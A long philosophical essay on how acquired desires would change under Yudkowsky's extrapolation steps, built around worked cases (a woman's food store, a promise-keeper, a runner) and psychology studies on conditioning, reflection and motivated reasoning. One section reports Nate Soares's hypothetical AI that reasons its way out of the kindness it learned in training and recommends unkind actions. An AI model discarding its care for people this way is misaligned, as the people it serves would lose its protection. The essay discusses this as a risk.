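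The procedure also seems to count stubborn desires as rational too easily. Brandt accepted that some desires cannot be extinguished because people learnt them so firmly when they were young, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that someone who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger would then have a rational desire to do so. Piper traces the problem to Brandt's idea of relevance, which counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. If a medical article on liver damage does not change someone's desire for alcoholic oblivion, the article is irrelevant by this definition.

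People often do resist facts in this way. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, observes that people often knowingly act against their own interests. Brandt's best defence is that calling a desire rational does not mean that one should act on it. His example is a congressman who recognises, in his rational moments, that his desire for alcohol must give way if it threatens his political career. He still wants alcohol when he knows the facts, but his career matters more to him. An extrapolation can treat the woman's food store similarly. She may still want full shelves after learning everything about them, yet decide to spend the money on visiting her daughter.

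### Whether learned likings fade

Brandt's theory predicts that if people come to like something because it accompanies something pleasant, they will like it less once the pleasant thing stops coming. Psychologists can partly test this prediction. They call this kind of learning evaluative conditioning, and they call removing the pleasant thing extinction.

*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (2020) reports seven experiments on newly learned likes and dislikes. Some formed through what people's own actions produced, and others formed more indirectly, because two separate patterns shared an element. Both effects were large, at 1.25 standard deviations for the likings that came from actions and 0.93 for the indirect ones. The researchers tested four versions of extinction and two of counterconditioning. These changed likings in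 some experiments but not in others, and in three of the seven they strengthened the likings that came from actions. The procedures were designed mainly to change the indirect likings, so the strengthening is not good evidence that extinction usually backfires, but it does suggest that ending a pairing does not reliably remove a liking.

The woman has not needed full shelves to avoid hunger for decades, but she still wants them. In a sense, those decades were a long extinction procedure, but an imperfect one, because she never let the shelves empty and so never found out that nothing bad would happen. By Brandt's theory, a month with half-empty shelves might teach her more than another thirty years with full ones.

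Explaining the pairing to people may have less effect than ending it. *Modulation of the N170 with Classical Conditioning* (2016) cites earlier work in which people were more likely to acquire a liking or dislike when they noticed which things went together. If so, many learned likings form in people who already know about the pairing, and pointing it out would tell them nothing new. This evidence is indirect, because noticing a connection while learning is different from reflecting on it years later. The study itself mostly failed to change how pleasant people found things, and it did not check whether they were aware of the pairings.

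Brandt also relied on the success of real therapies that present people with facts, but this is weaker support than it seems. Sennett points out that many of those therapies also use relaxation or hypnosis, methods Brandt excluded, so nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from the facts alone. In *Know Thyself?*, Leder raises a similar doubt about cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to replace harmful beliefs with better ones. Leder accepts that the therapy clearly works, but questions whether its theory correctly explains how.

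Sennett adds that drugs, rewards and punishments can also change desires. If a pill could end the woman's wish for full shelves, nobody would conclude that the wish had been a mistake. Information that could end the wish doesn't prove it was a mistake either, unless the information gives her a reason to stop wanting full shelves.

### How the facts are presented

Brandt wanted people to picture the facts vividly so that they would take them in fully, but vivid pictures can also feed a desire. Kavanagh, Andrade and May (2005), in *Imaginary Relish and Exquisite Torture*, argue that desire often begins with a passing thought, such as how nice a cup of coffee would be. If the thought brings pleasure or a sense of lack, people elaborate on it. They imagine the smell of the beans and the sound of the machine, and remember their last good cup. These images are pleasant for a moment, but they make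 people more aware of what they are missing, which prompts more images.

Miyazono discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, that the effects of a desire grow in proportion to how vividly we perceive or imagine things we associate with its object. So if the woman pictures her full shelves to examine her wish for them, the picture itself could make her want them more.

Kavanagh and colleagues describe conscious episodes of wanting, which come and go. A surge of longing during an afternoon's reflection does not show that the woman's wish for full shelves has become permanently stronger. Brandt would probably reply that she should wait for the longing to pass before she decides what she wants, because his 1998 list of defects includes the influence of temporary states. This is a good reply in the case of coffee, but it may be less helpful for the woman, whose images of empty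 shelves come back every time she opens the cupboard.

Some facts are also much easier to picture than others. An empty shelf, for example, is easier to picture than a 95% chance that nothing will go wrong. *Beyond the Obvious* cites several studies in which vivid information disproportionately influenced people's judgements. If this also happens during Brandt's procedure, the statistics that should calm the woman's old fear will tend to have too little influence on her.

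What people compare the object with may also matter. Hsee, Blount and colleagues show that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they judge options side by side or one at a time. They attribute this to some features being hard to judge without a comparison. A half-full larder might seem adequate to the woman until she sees a full one next to it. She knows well what owning a full store is like but has hardly any experience of living without one, so even after decades her comparison is one-sided.

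These effects are a serious problem for any claim that there is one thing a fully informed person would want. Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" does not settle how vividly to picture the out-of-date tins compared with the comfort of a full cupboard. A defender of Brandt could reply that both should be as vivid as possible, but vividness and good timing aren't facts, as Sennett notes, and Brandt had no clear reason to allow them while ruling out relaxation.

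The most practical response is to vary the presentation. A judge can have the woman consider the options separately and together, in pictures and in figures, and on good days and bad. If her desire weakens every time, the facts are probably the cause. If it weakens only after one film about food waste, the cause may be the film. Any remaining variation, including any caused by the order in which she hears the facts, belongs in the spread of the result.

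### Whether a desire should survive

Hubin makes a more basic objection, which would apply even if every presentation gave the same result. He argues that Brandt asks only whether a desire *would* survive the facts, when what matters is whether it *should*. Suppose you want to spend your life with someone, but the desire would not survive knowing every thought that person has ever had. If you will never know those thoughts, Hubin sees no reason why this should stop you. Similarly, someone who likes tripe may lose the appetite for it after repeatedly picturing where it comes from, but this squeamishness does not make tripe a bad choice for them. In Hubin's most extreme case, vivid awareness of the facts causes an electrochemical state in the brain that wipes out all desire.

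The desire for Megamotors shares, by contrast, should disappear, because the investor wants them only to make money and the shares will lose money. Hubin concludes that this kind of criticism applies to derived desires. A basic desire may still be unwise if it gets in the way of other things the person wants, but it gives the person some reason to act as long as they have it.

Brandt could reply that "should" brings back the kind of value judgement he was trying to avoid. Somebody has to decide which changes are proper, and their own values will influence the decision. This is a fair point, especially since Yudkowsky warns against people who meddle in others' lives. Hubin is also asking a slightly different question. He wants to know what gives a person reason to act today, while Yudkowsky's first step concerns what the person would want if they knew more.

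But a prediction of what someone would want can still go wrong in the ways Hubin describes. Suppose the woman stops wanting her food store after seeing close-up pictures of weevils in flour. If her own flour is clean, she has learned nothing from the pictures about whether she has a reason to keep it. One remedy is to ask her, once the disgust has worn off, whether she would give the weevils as a reason for wanting an emptier cupboard. If she says they merely put her off, the judge can leave that change out. This still requires judgement, but mainly the woman's rather than the judge's.

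### The argument from a desire's origin

Learning how a desire arose often seems like a reason to drop it. The woman might reason as follows:

1. I came to want full shelves because they kept me from going hungry.
2. They no longer do that.
3. So I have a reason to stop wanting full shelves.

If she still wants full shelves only because of hunger, the conclusion follows, but then her desire is derived, and the facts about the shops are enough to remove it. If she wants them for their own sake, the conclusion needs a further premise. One candidate, that nobody has a reason to keep a desire once the circumstances that produced it have gone, is far too broad. It implies that adults whose love for their mothers began with being fed and kept dry have no reason to go on loving them.

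A more plausible premise is that, by the woman's own standards, a desire that began in this way is not worth keeping for its own sake. Learning the origin of her desire gives her a reason to drop it only if she believes this.

The premise may seem unnecessary because we reason differently about beliefs. If I learn that I believe something only because a liar told me, I have a reason to doubt it, since beliefs are supposed to be true and liars are unreliable. But there is no such agreement about what free-standing desires are supposed to match. Hume, whose position Hubin largely defends, held that desires do not represent anything and so cannot be true or false.

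Derek Parfit disagreed, and wrote that it is irrational to want something that is "in no respect worth desiring". If he is right, a desire's origin can be evidence against it, because people who acquire desires in certain ways may be less likely to want things worth having. Hubin objects that Parfit asserts his claim about irrationality without showing that there is an outside standard that every rational person must accept. Even on Parfit's view, a desire's origin would not be decisive evidence, because a desire that began in fear may turn out to be for something worth wanting, just as a belief that began as prejudice can later turn out to be well supported.

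Brandt did offer people reasons to care whether their desires are rational. According to Hubin, he argued that people prefer rational desires and that irrational ones tend to be bad for them. But he admitted that the argument "doesn't work" for anyone uninterested in happiness or in avoiding inner conflict, so he too relies on something the person already wants. Whether the woman would endorse having her desire is a question that belongs mainly to the step in which people become who they wish to be.

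An observer may still feel that wanting full shelves for no further reason makes no sense. Hubin discusses a similar complaint about a character, Scarlet, who wants just a saucer of mud. If she explained that the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of it, we would understand her better. But if she wants to hold the mud, she has a reason to hold it whether or not we understand her. Likewise, knowing about the woman's hungry years makes her desire easier to understand but no more or less justified.

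Learning a desire's origin can also show that a judge has misclassified it. Someone who has always said they value achievement for itself may remember those school reports and realise they are still afraid of being unloved. Their desire was at least partly derived, so the judge should reclassify it and ask again whether achievement serves its purpose. The history matters here because it reveals what the desire depends on now.

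### The three desires after learning more

The woman's desire for a full store weakens but probably survives. Learning the facts about the shops reduces its strength from 7 to 3.25, and she would accept those facts as soon as she heard them, so the distance is short. The remaining free-standing part, with a strength of 3, is harder to predict. Reflecting on the untypical years in which she began might weaken it, while pride or vivid memories might strengthen it. If it could end up between 2 and 3.5 (again, made-up figures), the strength of her whole desire would be between 2.25 and 3.75, and a judge should report that full range.

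Other desires may also outweigh a desire more often once it is weaker. Before she learnt about the shops, the woman may have had good reason to spend money on tins rather than train tickets. With the desire's strength at 3.25, she may have more reason to buy the tickets. She would still want full shelves, but acting on her volition might mean helping her to keep a smaller store.

The man who keeps his promises loses very little of his desire to do so when he knows more. He already knows that nobody will punish him for breaking them, so that fact changes nothing. If he learns how much other people plan around his word, the part of his desire that concerns them will probably grow. He may also learn that some of his promises no longer matter to anyone, or that keeping one would do harm, and then he would have less reason to keep those. His wish to keep his word to someone who has died does not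 depend on such facts.

Vivid memories of childhood punishment might make him resent the practice of promising. Once he has calmed down, a judge should ask him whether the fear he felt at six is a reason to break his word now. Most people in his position would probably say no, because they object only to how they learnt the lesson.

The runner's case shows a limit of this step. He can suppose that running does nothing for his health, but he cannot learn this, because running is good for him. Learning exactly how good it is may strengthen the derived part of his desire, making it even harder to tell whether there is also a free-standing part. This hardly matters for this step, since he would want to run either way.

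If a runner's doctor found that running did his particular heart no more good than walking, and his desire to run were purely derived, he would be just as happy to walk. If he also loved running, he would keep going, and no fact about his heart would show that he was making a mistake. He began running because a doctor told him to, and desires that come from a teacher's suggestion are suspect under Brandt's 1998 list. But he now has years of experience of running and knows what it is like much better than his doctor does.

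## The effect of thinking faster

People often have all the facts they need but have never put them together. The woman with the food store may know what her tins cost, how many she throws away each spring and what a train ticket to her daughter's town costs, but never have done the sum. More thought could change what she wants even if she learned nothing new. A judge has to hold her information fixed to find out what thought does by itself.

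### Three ropes and a teddy bear

In Yudkowsky's banana example, the climber needs only another week's thought to switch from ropes and sticks to three ropes and a teddy bear, though Yudkowsky doesn't explain what the teddy bear is for. Unlike Fred, who was wrong about where the diamond was, the climber doesn't have to be wrong about anything. The ropes and sticks might well work, but they are clumsier than a method the climber could have thought of.

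The step also makes people smarter. Yudkowsky means straightforward extensions of how a person already thinks, such as more computing power or more neurons. Speed and cleverness could affect the distance of a result differently. If the woman's mind ran a thousand times faster, she could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and could probably take her old self through the reasoning afterwards. If she became much cleverer, her old self might not be able to follow it, and the distance would be greater.

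Thinking faster affects derived desires much as it does in the banana example. The woman's desire has a strength of 7 as long as she sees an 80% chance of needing her store. Suppose she thinks it over and realises that in three-quarters of those emergencies she could stay with her daughter, who lives above a grocer's shop. She has always known about the shop, but never considered it when planning for a bad year. She now sees a 20% chance of needing the store, so the strength of her desire falls to 0.2 × 5 + 3 = 4.

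The 3 stays the same, because if she wants full shelves for their own sake, a bed at her daughter's is no substitute. Whether she would keep this free-standing part of the desire after more thought is still an open question. She might recognize it as a clumsy means to an end and drop it, or she might find more and more reasons to keep it.

### Replacing a desire with a better tool

Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that reflection can get rid of such desires, although his subject is AI. He is answering people who hope that an AI trained among other agents would become kind, much as humans do.

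In his view, human kindness is a means that became an end. Kind ancestors had more children, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances and win trust. But a reputation for honesty could also win trust, as could a mind that others can easily read. Soares imagines an AI that has picked up some kindness in training. It is kind when it reasons about particular people but recommends various unkind things when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. On reflection, it might decide that the game theory is right, remove its kindness, and use "other tools that do the same work just as well".

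People can't remove a desire so cleanly, but Soares thinks reflection can also overturn what they enjoy. Someone may love being snide about a rival group while having a slight doubt about it. After enough reflection, the person comes to agree with the doubt and gives up being snide. The pleasure was much stronger than the doubt, but Soares thinks we can infer little from this about which would remain after reflection. If he is right, the 3 in the woman's formula measures how much she wants full shelves today and is a poor guide to whether she would still want them after a year's thought.

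Soares calls his specific stories implausible, but he uses them to support the general claim that small differences in how a mind settles its inner conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up wanting.

A reader objected in the comments that if a mind's free-standing desires are changing, it is doing more than clearing up inconsistencies among its means. The reader argued that the mind could become consistent in several ways, each with different final goals, and asked what criterion it would use to choose between them.

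The woman's case shows why this is a good objection. Suppose she notices that full shelves and money in the bank both make her feel safe, and that money does it more cheaply. If she wants full shelves only in order to feel safe, she has a good reason to save the money instead. But if she wants them for their own sake, money in the bank doesn't give her what she wants. Money would be a better substitute only if she first stopped wanting full shelves for their own sake, and nothing about the money gives her a reason to stop.

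When the woman has too little money for both tins and train tickets, more thought may help her find a cheaper way to have both. The case is harder if she will always buy the train tickets, because the gap on her shelf will then remain and wanting it filled only makes her miserable. She might then reasonably wish to be rid of the desire. But that is a wish about which desires to have, so it belongs to the step of becoming who one wishes to be, and she could not have reached it just by comparing ways to satisfy the desires she has.

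Another commenter suggested that an agent that already values kindness, and approves of valuing it, would avoid settling its conflicts in ways that it foresaw would destroy its kindness. On this view, Soares's argument works best for half-formed desires. Soares also thinks timing matters, because an AI that finds a better means before kindness has become one of its ends may never come to value kindness as an end. The woman's wish for full shelves is decades old, so it is probably past that stage, though she may never have asked herself whether she approves of it.

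Reflecting on what a desire is for can also leave it unchanged. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives the example of parents, who probably wouldn't stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes, even though parental love evolved because it spread genes. The comparison with acquired desires is loose, because spreading genes was never the parents' own purpose, whereas avoiding hunger was the woman's. But she could be in a similar position if she had stopped thinking about hunger years ago.

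### Talking oneself further into it

A year's thought could equally make the woman keener on her store. She might reflect that full shelves let her feed unexpected guests, that her mother would have been proud of them, and that she has always disliked people who live from day to day. She knew all this already, but now she counts it in favour of the store.

The psychologist Abraham Tesser studied a simple version of this in the 1970s. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he and his colleagues told students about invented strangers with either likeable or unlikeable traits, then asked some of the students to think quietly about the strangers for a few minutes. Afterwards, those students liked the likeable strangers more and the unlikeable ones less.

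Tesser's explanation, according to Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), was that thinking about something makes people's beliefs about it more consistently favourable or unfavourable. For example, someone who likes a stranger but knows one awkward fact about him may find a charitable reading of that fact. On the traditional account, people given more time also come up with more thoughts that agree with their attitude. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, add that people's judgements about their own thoughts may also matter.

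Tormala and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the effect repeatedly. More recently, Rebollar (2022) asked some people to assign personality traits to supporters and opponents of legal abortion, while others listed synonyms. Those who assigned traits ended up warmer towards the people who agreed with them and colder towards those who didn't. But Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*, found only a small shift towards more extreme attitudes after mere thought.

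These experiments measured attitudes, mostly towards other people, and liking a stranger is not the same as wanting something for its own sake. But they cast some doubt on Yudkowsky's suggestion that thinking faster makes people's volitions more coherent with one another. He has in mind disagreements that come from poor solutions to a problem, and more thought may well settle those. However, if two people start with mildly opposed feelings about thrift, thinking about it alone for a few minutes could leave them further apart.

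### Looking for reasons

Asking people to explain their feelings can have a very different effect from letting them dwell on a subject. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and was unexpectedly offered one to take home, which she chose in private.

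Twenty of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter phoned the women to ask whether they had kept the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they still liked it, and how much they would want for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, by about 0.5 on a standardised scale, although when they chose their posters they had liked them at least as much as the others had liked theirs.

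Wilson and colleagues think that people give reasons that are easy to put into words, even if these had little to do with how they felt. The women found about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, although the comparison group disliked those posters. They then adopted the attitude that their reasons implied. Their old taste seems to have come back once the poster was on the wall and they had stopped analysing it.

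Yudkowsky himself objected to giving Fred box A partly because Fred would look back and wish he had chosen the other box. By that test, the women who didn't stop to explain themselves chose something closer to their volition, though one could reply that the new attitudes were better informed and that the women's first reactions were mere impulse. An earlier study, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), is weaker evidence for this. Students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters, but someone who prefers a jam that experts dislike hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

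This is a particular danger with acquired desires, because the original purpose is usually the easiest reason to put into words. If someone asks the woman why she keeps so much food, she will probably mention hunger. She may then notice that this is a weak reason nowadays and decide that she hardly wants the store. A month later, a gap on the shelf bothers her as much as ever. Her volition would look muddled, perhaps only because the judge asked her just after she had analysed her desire. It would be better to wait a few weeks and ask again.

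How much people know about the object may matter too. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who analysed their reasons were much less satisfied later, with an average score of −0.54 against 0.21 for the comparison group. Among women who had taken more courses, the averages were −0.02 and 0.14. With so few women, the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. But the pattern fits an earlier finding that people who knew more about politics gave reasons that agreed better with each other and with what they already felt. The woman has kept a food store for decades, so she presumably understands her feelings about it better than most students understand their feelings about posters.

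### Good reasoners and unwelcome answers

Yudkowsky's step makes people smarter as well as giving them more time, and being smarter can help people defend what they already want. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively. They asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a table of results, either from a trial of a skin cream or from a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed guns.

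The tables were deliberately tricky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 90 people who didn't use it got better and 30 got worse. The 200 stands out, but two cream users got better for every one who got worse, compared with three for every one among people who didn't use it, so the cream users did worse. In the experiment, 59% of people gave the wrong answer.

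When the table was about skin cream, people with better number skills did better, whatever their politics. When it was about guns, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics. This gap was 45 percentage points for people with high scores on a test of number skills and 25 points for people with low scores. Kahan and colleagues think skilled people put in the effort when the easy answer is unwelcome, and otherwise accept it like everybody else.

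The woman might do this by carefully checking any calculation that supports emptying her shelves for flaws, and she would find more of them if she were cleverer. But she might accept the first calculation that supports filling the shelves.

But later studies have mostly failed to find that number skills make the bias worse. Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not reproduce the result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) tested five contentious issues on a large, nationally representative American sample. People were still more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but those with better number skills were more accurate whether or not it did. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper from 2024, lists five studies that did not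 find the effect, including these two. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), people with better number skills gave less lopsided readings of two opposed studies, but the evidence on whether those skills reduced people's tendency to favour their own side was inconclusive.

All of these studies compare different people, whereas the extrapolation gives the same person more thought. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) came closer by randomly assigning about 1,200 Swedes to work either with a 45-second limit or with as much time as they liked. People again misread tables that conflicted with their views. For example, those who put equality before free choice in hiring were 13 percentage points less likely to see that companies with gender quotas had done worse in an invented study. The time limit made no difference to this bias. People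 with better number skills tended to be less biased when the table was about refugees and crime, but more biased when it was about quotas.

So the evidence that cleverness entrenches people's views is weak, but these experiments also give no reason to expect a little extra time to free anyone from a bias. The tables in the experiments have right answers to check people's conclusions against, which a judge of desires lacks. If the woman wants fuller shelves after a year's thought, nobody can check whether she has understood something or merely persuaded herself.

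The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related puzzle in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* about people who believe that there is no independent truth about what matters, and that the right answer is whatever they would conclude on reflection. He asks what kind of inquiry this reflection could be if reaching a conclusion is what makes it true. One possible reply is that the woman can still make mistakes along the way. She can add up wrongly, forget something she knows, or check only the calculations she dislikes. A judge can correct those mistakes without having a view on how full her shelves should be.

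### From a few minutes to a year

Tesser's students thought for a few minutes, and Wilson's had half a page for each poster. The Swedes typically took 56 seconds over each table without a time limit and 32 seconds with one. A year contains about 70,000 waking periods of five minutes, so these results should not simply be scaled up to a year of thinking.

The effects may not keep growing. People run out of new thoughts about a stranger or a shelf. In an early experiment on the same effect, thinking made more difference to people who started with four thoughts about the object than to those who started with eight. The woman has had decades to collect thoughts about her store, so she may have done most of her polarising already. Wilson and colleagues mention another study in which people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once, though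 four sessions are far fewer than a year's worth.

Unlike a laboratory session, a year would also give people time to get bored with an argument, return to it in a different mood, and notice that a reason they found excellent in March looks silly in June. Yudkowsky used to be a strict libertarian who ruled out even the smallest interference with people who hadn't consented. He writes that he "learned more, thought longer", and is no longer sure. Long reflection seems to have weakened his conviction, though not by itself, since he had also learned more.

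The experiments are better evidence that the kind of thinking matters. Min compared the two kinds directly and found that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing reasons made them slightly less extreme. Wilson and colleagues add that concentrating on a feeling can strengthen it. An instruction to think for a year is therefore incomplete unless it says how to think. The woman could end up wanting her full shelves more after a year of picturing them, or less after a year of explaining why she wants them. A judge could have her do both, with breaks in between, and add any difference in the results to the spread.

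### Whether a year of thinking includes a year of running

The runner raises a different problem, because his love of running may depend on running. In an ordinary year he would run perhaps 300 times. According to Brauer (1995), repeated exposure to a thing can make people's attitudes to it more extreme even when nothing new happens around them, and so can repeatedly expressing an attitude. Allport would expect something similar if the runner is still improving. The runner might therefore end the year loving running more, without having thought about it much.

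In Yudkowsky's upgrade, the person has to "sit down and think for a year". Taken literally, this would mean a year without running, which could weaken the runner's desire or turn it into a craving like the one Allport's banker had for the sea. We would learn little from either change about the effect of thought. It seems fairer to imagine the runner's mind sped up a thousand times, so that he does a year's thinking in a day and misses at most one run.

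This man can think about running without doing more of it, because he has years of memories to enjoy and compare. Someone who had only just taken it up might find it hard to think about without doing it, and a year in an armchair could then favour desires that are easy to satisfy in one. But if new runs counted as thought, so would new injuries, and so would meeting a cyclist and falling in love. Practice fits better with the fifty years of growing up, and a judge who leaves it out here should include it there.

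### A year's thought about food, promises and running

The woman's desire for a full store probably gets weaker, mainly because she thinks of other ways to avoid going hungry. Her plan to stay with her daughter cut the derived part from 4 to 1. The free-standing part could get stronger or weaker. If it ended up between 2 and 4, her whole desire would be between 3 and 5. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but the range should probably be wider than it was for new facts, since so much depends on how she spends the year. The distance is short for the new plan, which she would accept as soon as someone mentioned it. The distance would be longer if she lost the free-standing part after months of argument with herself, and a neighbour should not act on such a result on her behalf.

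The man who keeps his promises might reason like Soares's AI. He wants people to trust him, and they would if he had a good reputation, even if he broke the promises nobody could check. But he would have to work out each time whether anyone could find out, and he might get it wrong. People are also quite good at spotting those who only pretend to care. Soares reports this argument as part of the view he opposes, and doubts that such considerations would keep an AI kind, but they apply well enough to a man living among neighbours. Really wanting to keep his word may be his best way to earn trust, though if he wants to keep it for its own sake, he wasn't doing so to earn trust in the first place.

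If the man thought for a year, he would probably also find inconsistencies. Perhaps he would never let down a friend, but forgets what he promised to people he will not meet again. Soares mentions a similar inconsistency, that people act on their wish to save a drowning child only in certain situations. The man could become consistent by taking all his promises seriously, or by deciding that he really cares about his friends. More thought doesn't settle which he should choose, and a slight difference in his starting point could decide it. Either way, he would still care about keeping his promises to friends. He might not care about keeping a promise to someone who has since died, so a judge should report both outcomes for that promise unless his other commitments clearly favour one.

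Thinking can help the runner find other ways to stay healthy. New facts could not do this, because he already knows that cycling exists and that his doctor would be just as pleased with it. If he runs only for his health, and cycling would suit him better, he should be as happy to switch as the climber was to give up the sticks. If he loves running, cycling would satisfy his doctor, but he would still want to run.

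He should not decide straight after listing his reasons, though. "It's good for my heart" is much easier to put into words than whatever he enjoys about a cold morning, so the list may favor the bicycle. He might buy one and want to go back to running three weeks later.

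## The effect of becoming who one wishes to be

The woman with the food store has a sister who grew up in the same house during the same lean years. The sister's store is just as full, and she would keep it no matter how reliable the shops became. On the scale used so far, the free-standing part of each woman's desire has a strength of 3. But the woman is tired of caring about gaps on a shelf and wishes she could stop, whereas her sister likes being someone who never runs out of anything. If both became the people they wish to be, the woman would lose this part of her desire and her sister would keep it.

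More facts and more thought change what people believe and how well they have reasoned. The test of a desire in this step is whether its owner wants to have it. The formula for the strength of a desire leaves this out, since two people with the same b, v and a can feel quite differently about having the desire.

### Fred's hope to hate nobody

Fred hates Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. He has persuaded himself that killing Steve would protect people. Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version, in which Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. In that version, murdering Steve on Fred's behalf would clearly not help Fred. The case is harder when Fred thinks he is protecting people, because he does not recognise the hatred he would disown.

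Fred's wish to be free of hatred comes from his hope of becoming one of the "celestial beings of pure energy" that the people of his islands believe in. Yudkowsky supposes that this wish would keep growing after Fred found out that the beings are a myth, so it passes the same test as a free-standing desire. If Fred had wanted to stop hating only to become a celestial being, he would have lost interest once he learnt that there were none.

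A judge can imagine the woman's unwanted feeling fading, as Yudkowsky does with Fred's hatred, but first has to find out exactly what she wants to be rid of. If it is the worry, the judge should imagine the worry fading and see whether she still wants full shelves. She might still like the look of them, as other people like a full bookcase. In that case, removing the whole desire would take away more than she wished to lose.

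Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would call the distance to Fred's change of heart short, not medium. We would then treat Fred's later regret much like his regret at opening the wrong box. The woman's case is already closer to this, because she says she would rather not mind.

This step does not remove a desire just because it is bad. If Fred were content with his hatred, he would still have it after becoming who he wished to be. Yudkowsky would still refuse to murder Steve, but for a different reason, since he does not think he has to help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics.

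### Wanting to want something

In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made second-order desires central to his account of what a person is. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, describes his comparison of three drug addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, and he takes the drug against his own will. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him.

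Frankfurt was explaining free will, but his addicts also show how much this step depends on the person who has the desire. The step would remove the unwilling addict's craving and protect the willing addict's. It would do nothing to the wanton's, because there is nobody he wishes to be. Most people are probably wantons about most of their acquired desires, in that they have never asked themselves whether, for example, they want to be someone who likes a full larder. A judge should not invent a wish for them, but the other three steps can still change such a desire.

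Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act. A novelist might want to feel a miser's longing for gold in order to write about it, without wanting to hoard any. The woman might not mind the urge to fill a half-empty shelf, as long as she doesn't spend her train fare on tins. It is therefore worth asking her both whether she would rather not feel the desire and whether she would rather not act on it. If she objects only to acting on it, the judge should imagine her still wanting full shelves but buying the train ticket.

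### An adviser who puts himself in your place

A person who has become who they wished to be may need different things from the person who did the wishing. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deals with a similar problem by separating the two. He imagines turning a person, A, into A+ by giving him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Asking what A+ wants for himself would be the wrong question, because A+ has all the information and wants no more, while A may need some badly.

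In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but he would still want Lonnie to want them. His advice depends on facts about the actual Lonnie, including his current tastes and the new ones he can acquire.

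Railton's adviser, A+, is better informed than A and reasons better, but need not be any closer to A's ideals, so A+ is a different person from the one in Yudkowsky's third step. It is still useful here to separate what the adviser wants for himself from what he would want A to do. The woman as she wishes to be is perfectly calm in front of an empty cupboard and wants no store for herself. A judge who simply copied this preference would clear the shelves of someone who still lies awake worrying about them. But if he asked the calm woman what she would want her worried self to do, she might suggest letting the store shrink by a shelf a year.

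She might also be mistaken. Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A, and that giving people information can disturb the interests one is trying to measure. A woman who no longer minds gaps may have forgotten how much they used to bother her.

### The sisters, the promises and the morning run

The woman doesn't wish to become indifferent to going hungry, so the derived part of her desire keeps its strength of 4. If she disowns all of the free-standing part, the total strength of her desire falls to 4. If the worry accounts for 2 of the free-standing part's 3 and she would happily keep the rest, the total falls to 5. Her sister's desire keeps its full strength of 7.

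The man who keeps his promises is proud of it. He would be ashamed to be someone who broke his word whenever it was safe to, so becoming more like the man he wants to be would strengthen his desire to keep his promises. It might also settle whether he should take promises to strangers as seriously as promises to friends, which a year's thought could not. If he wishes to be a man anyone can trust to keep his word, he would take both equally seriously. He may still want to lose what is left of his childhood dread of punishment and keep his promises without it.

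The runner might keep or lose his desire to run if he became who he wishes to be. He likes being disciplined and would hate to become a man who stays in bed when it rains, which supports the running. But he also wishes he were an easy-going father. He is irritable on days when he misses his run, and on other days he is out of the house while his children have breakfast, so this wish counts against running, at least at breakfast time.

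According to Yudkowsky, the wish to be a better person can increase or reduce the spread of an extrapolation. It can increase the spread when someone has not decided what kind of person to be, because hundreds of other decisions may depend on that one. But someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, which would reduce the spread. The runner may also have a third option. If he ran in the evenings, he could be at breakfast every day, and he might find that the only thing he wanted to lose was his bad temper. If no such arrangement exists, the judge has to report both results.

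### When the wish is acquired too

The sister acquired her wish to be thrifty from her mother, who praised thrift because it got the family through the winter. The sister now admires thrift even in people who have no need of it. She therefore has two acquired desires, one for full shelves and one to be the sort of woman who keeps them, and this step preserves the first because of the second. The woman may have acquired her wish to be carefree too, perhaps from a husband who laughed at her cupboards. If so, this step would preserve one sister's desire for full shelves and remove the other's because one took her ideal from her mother and the other from her husband.

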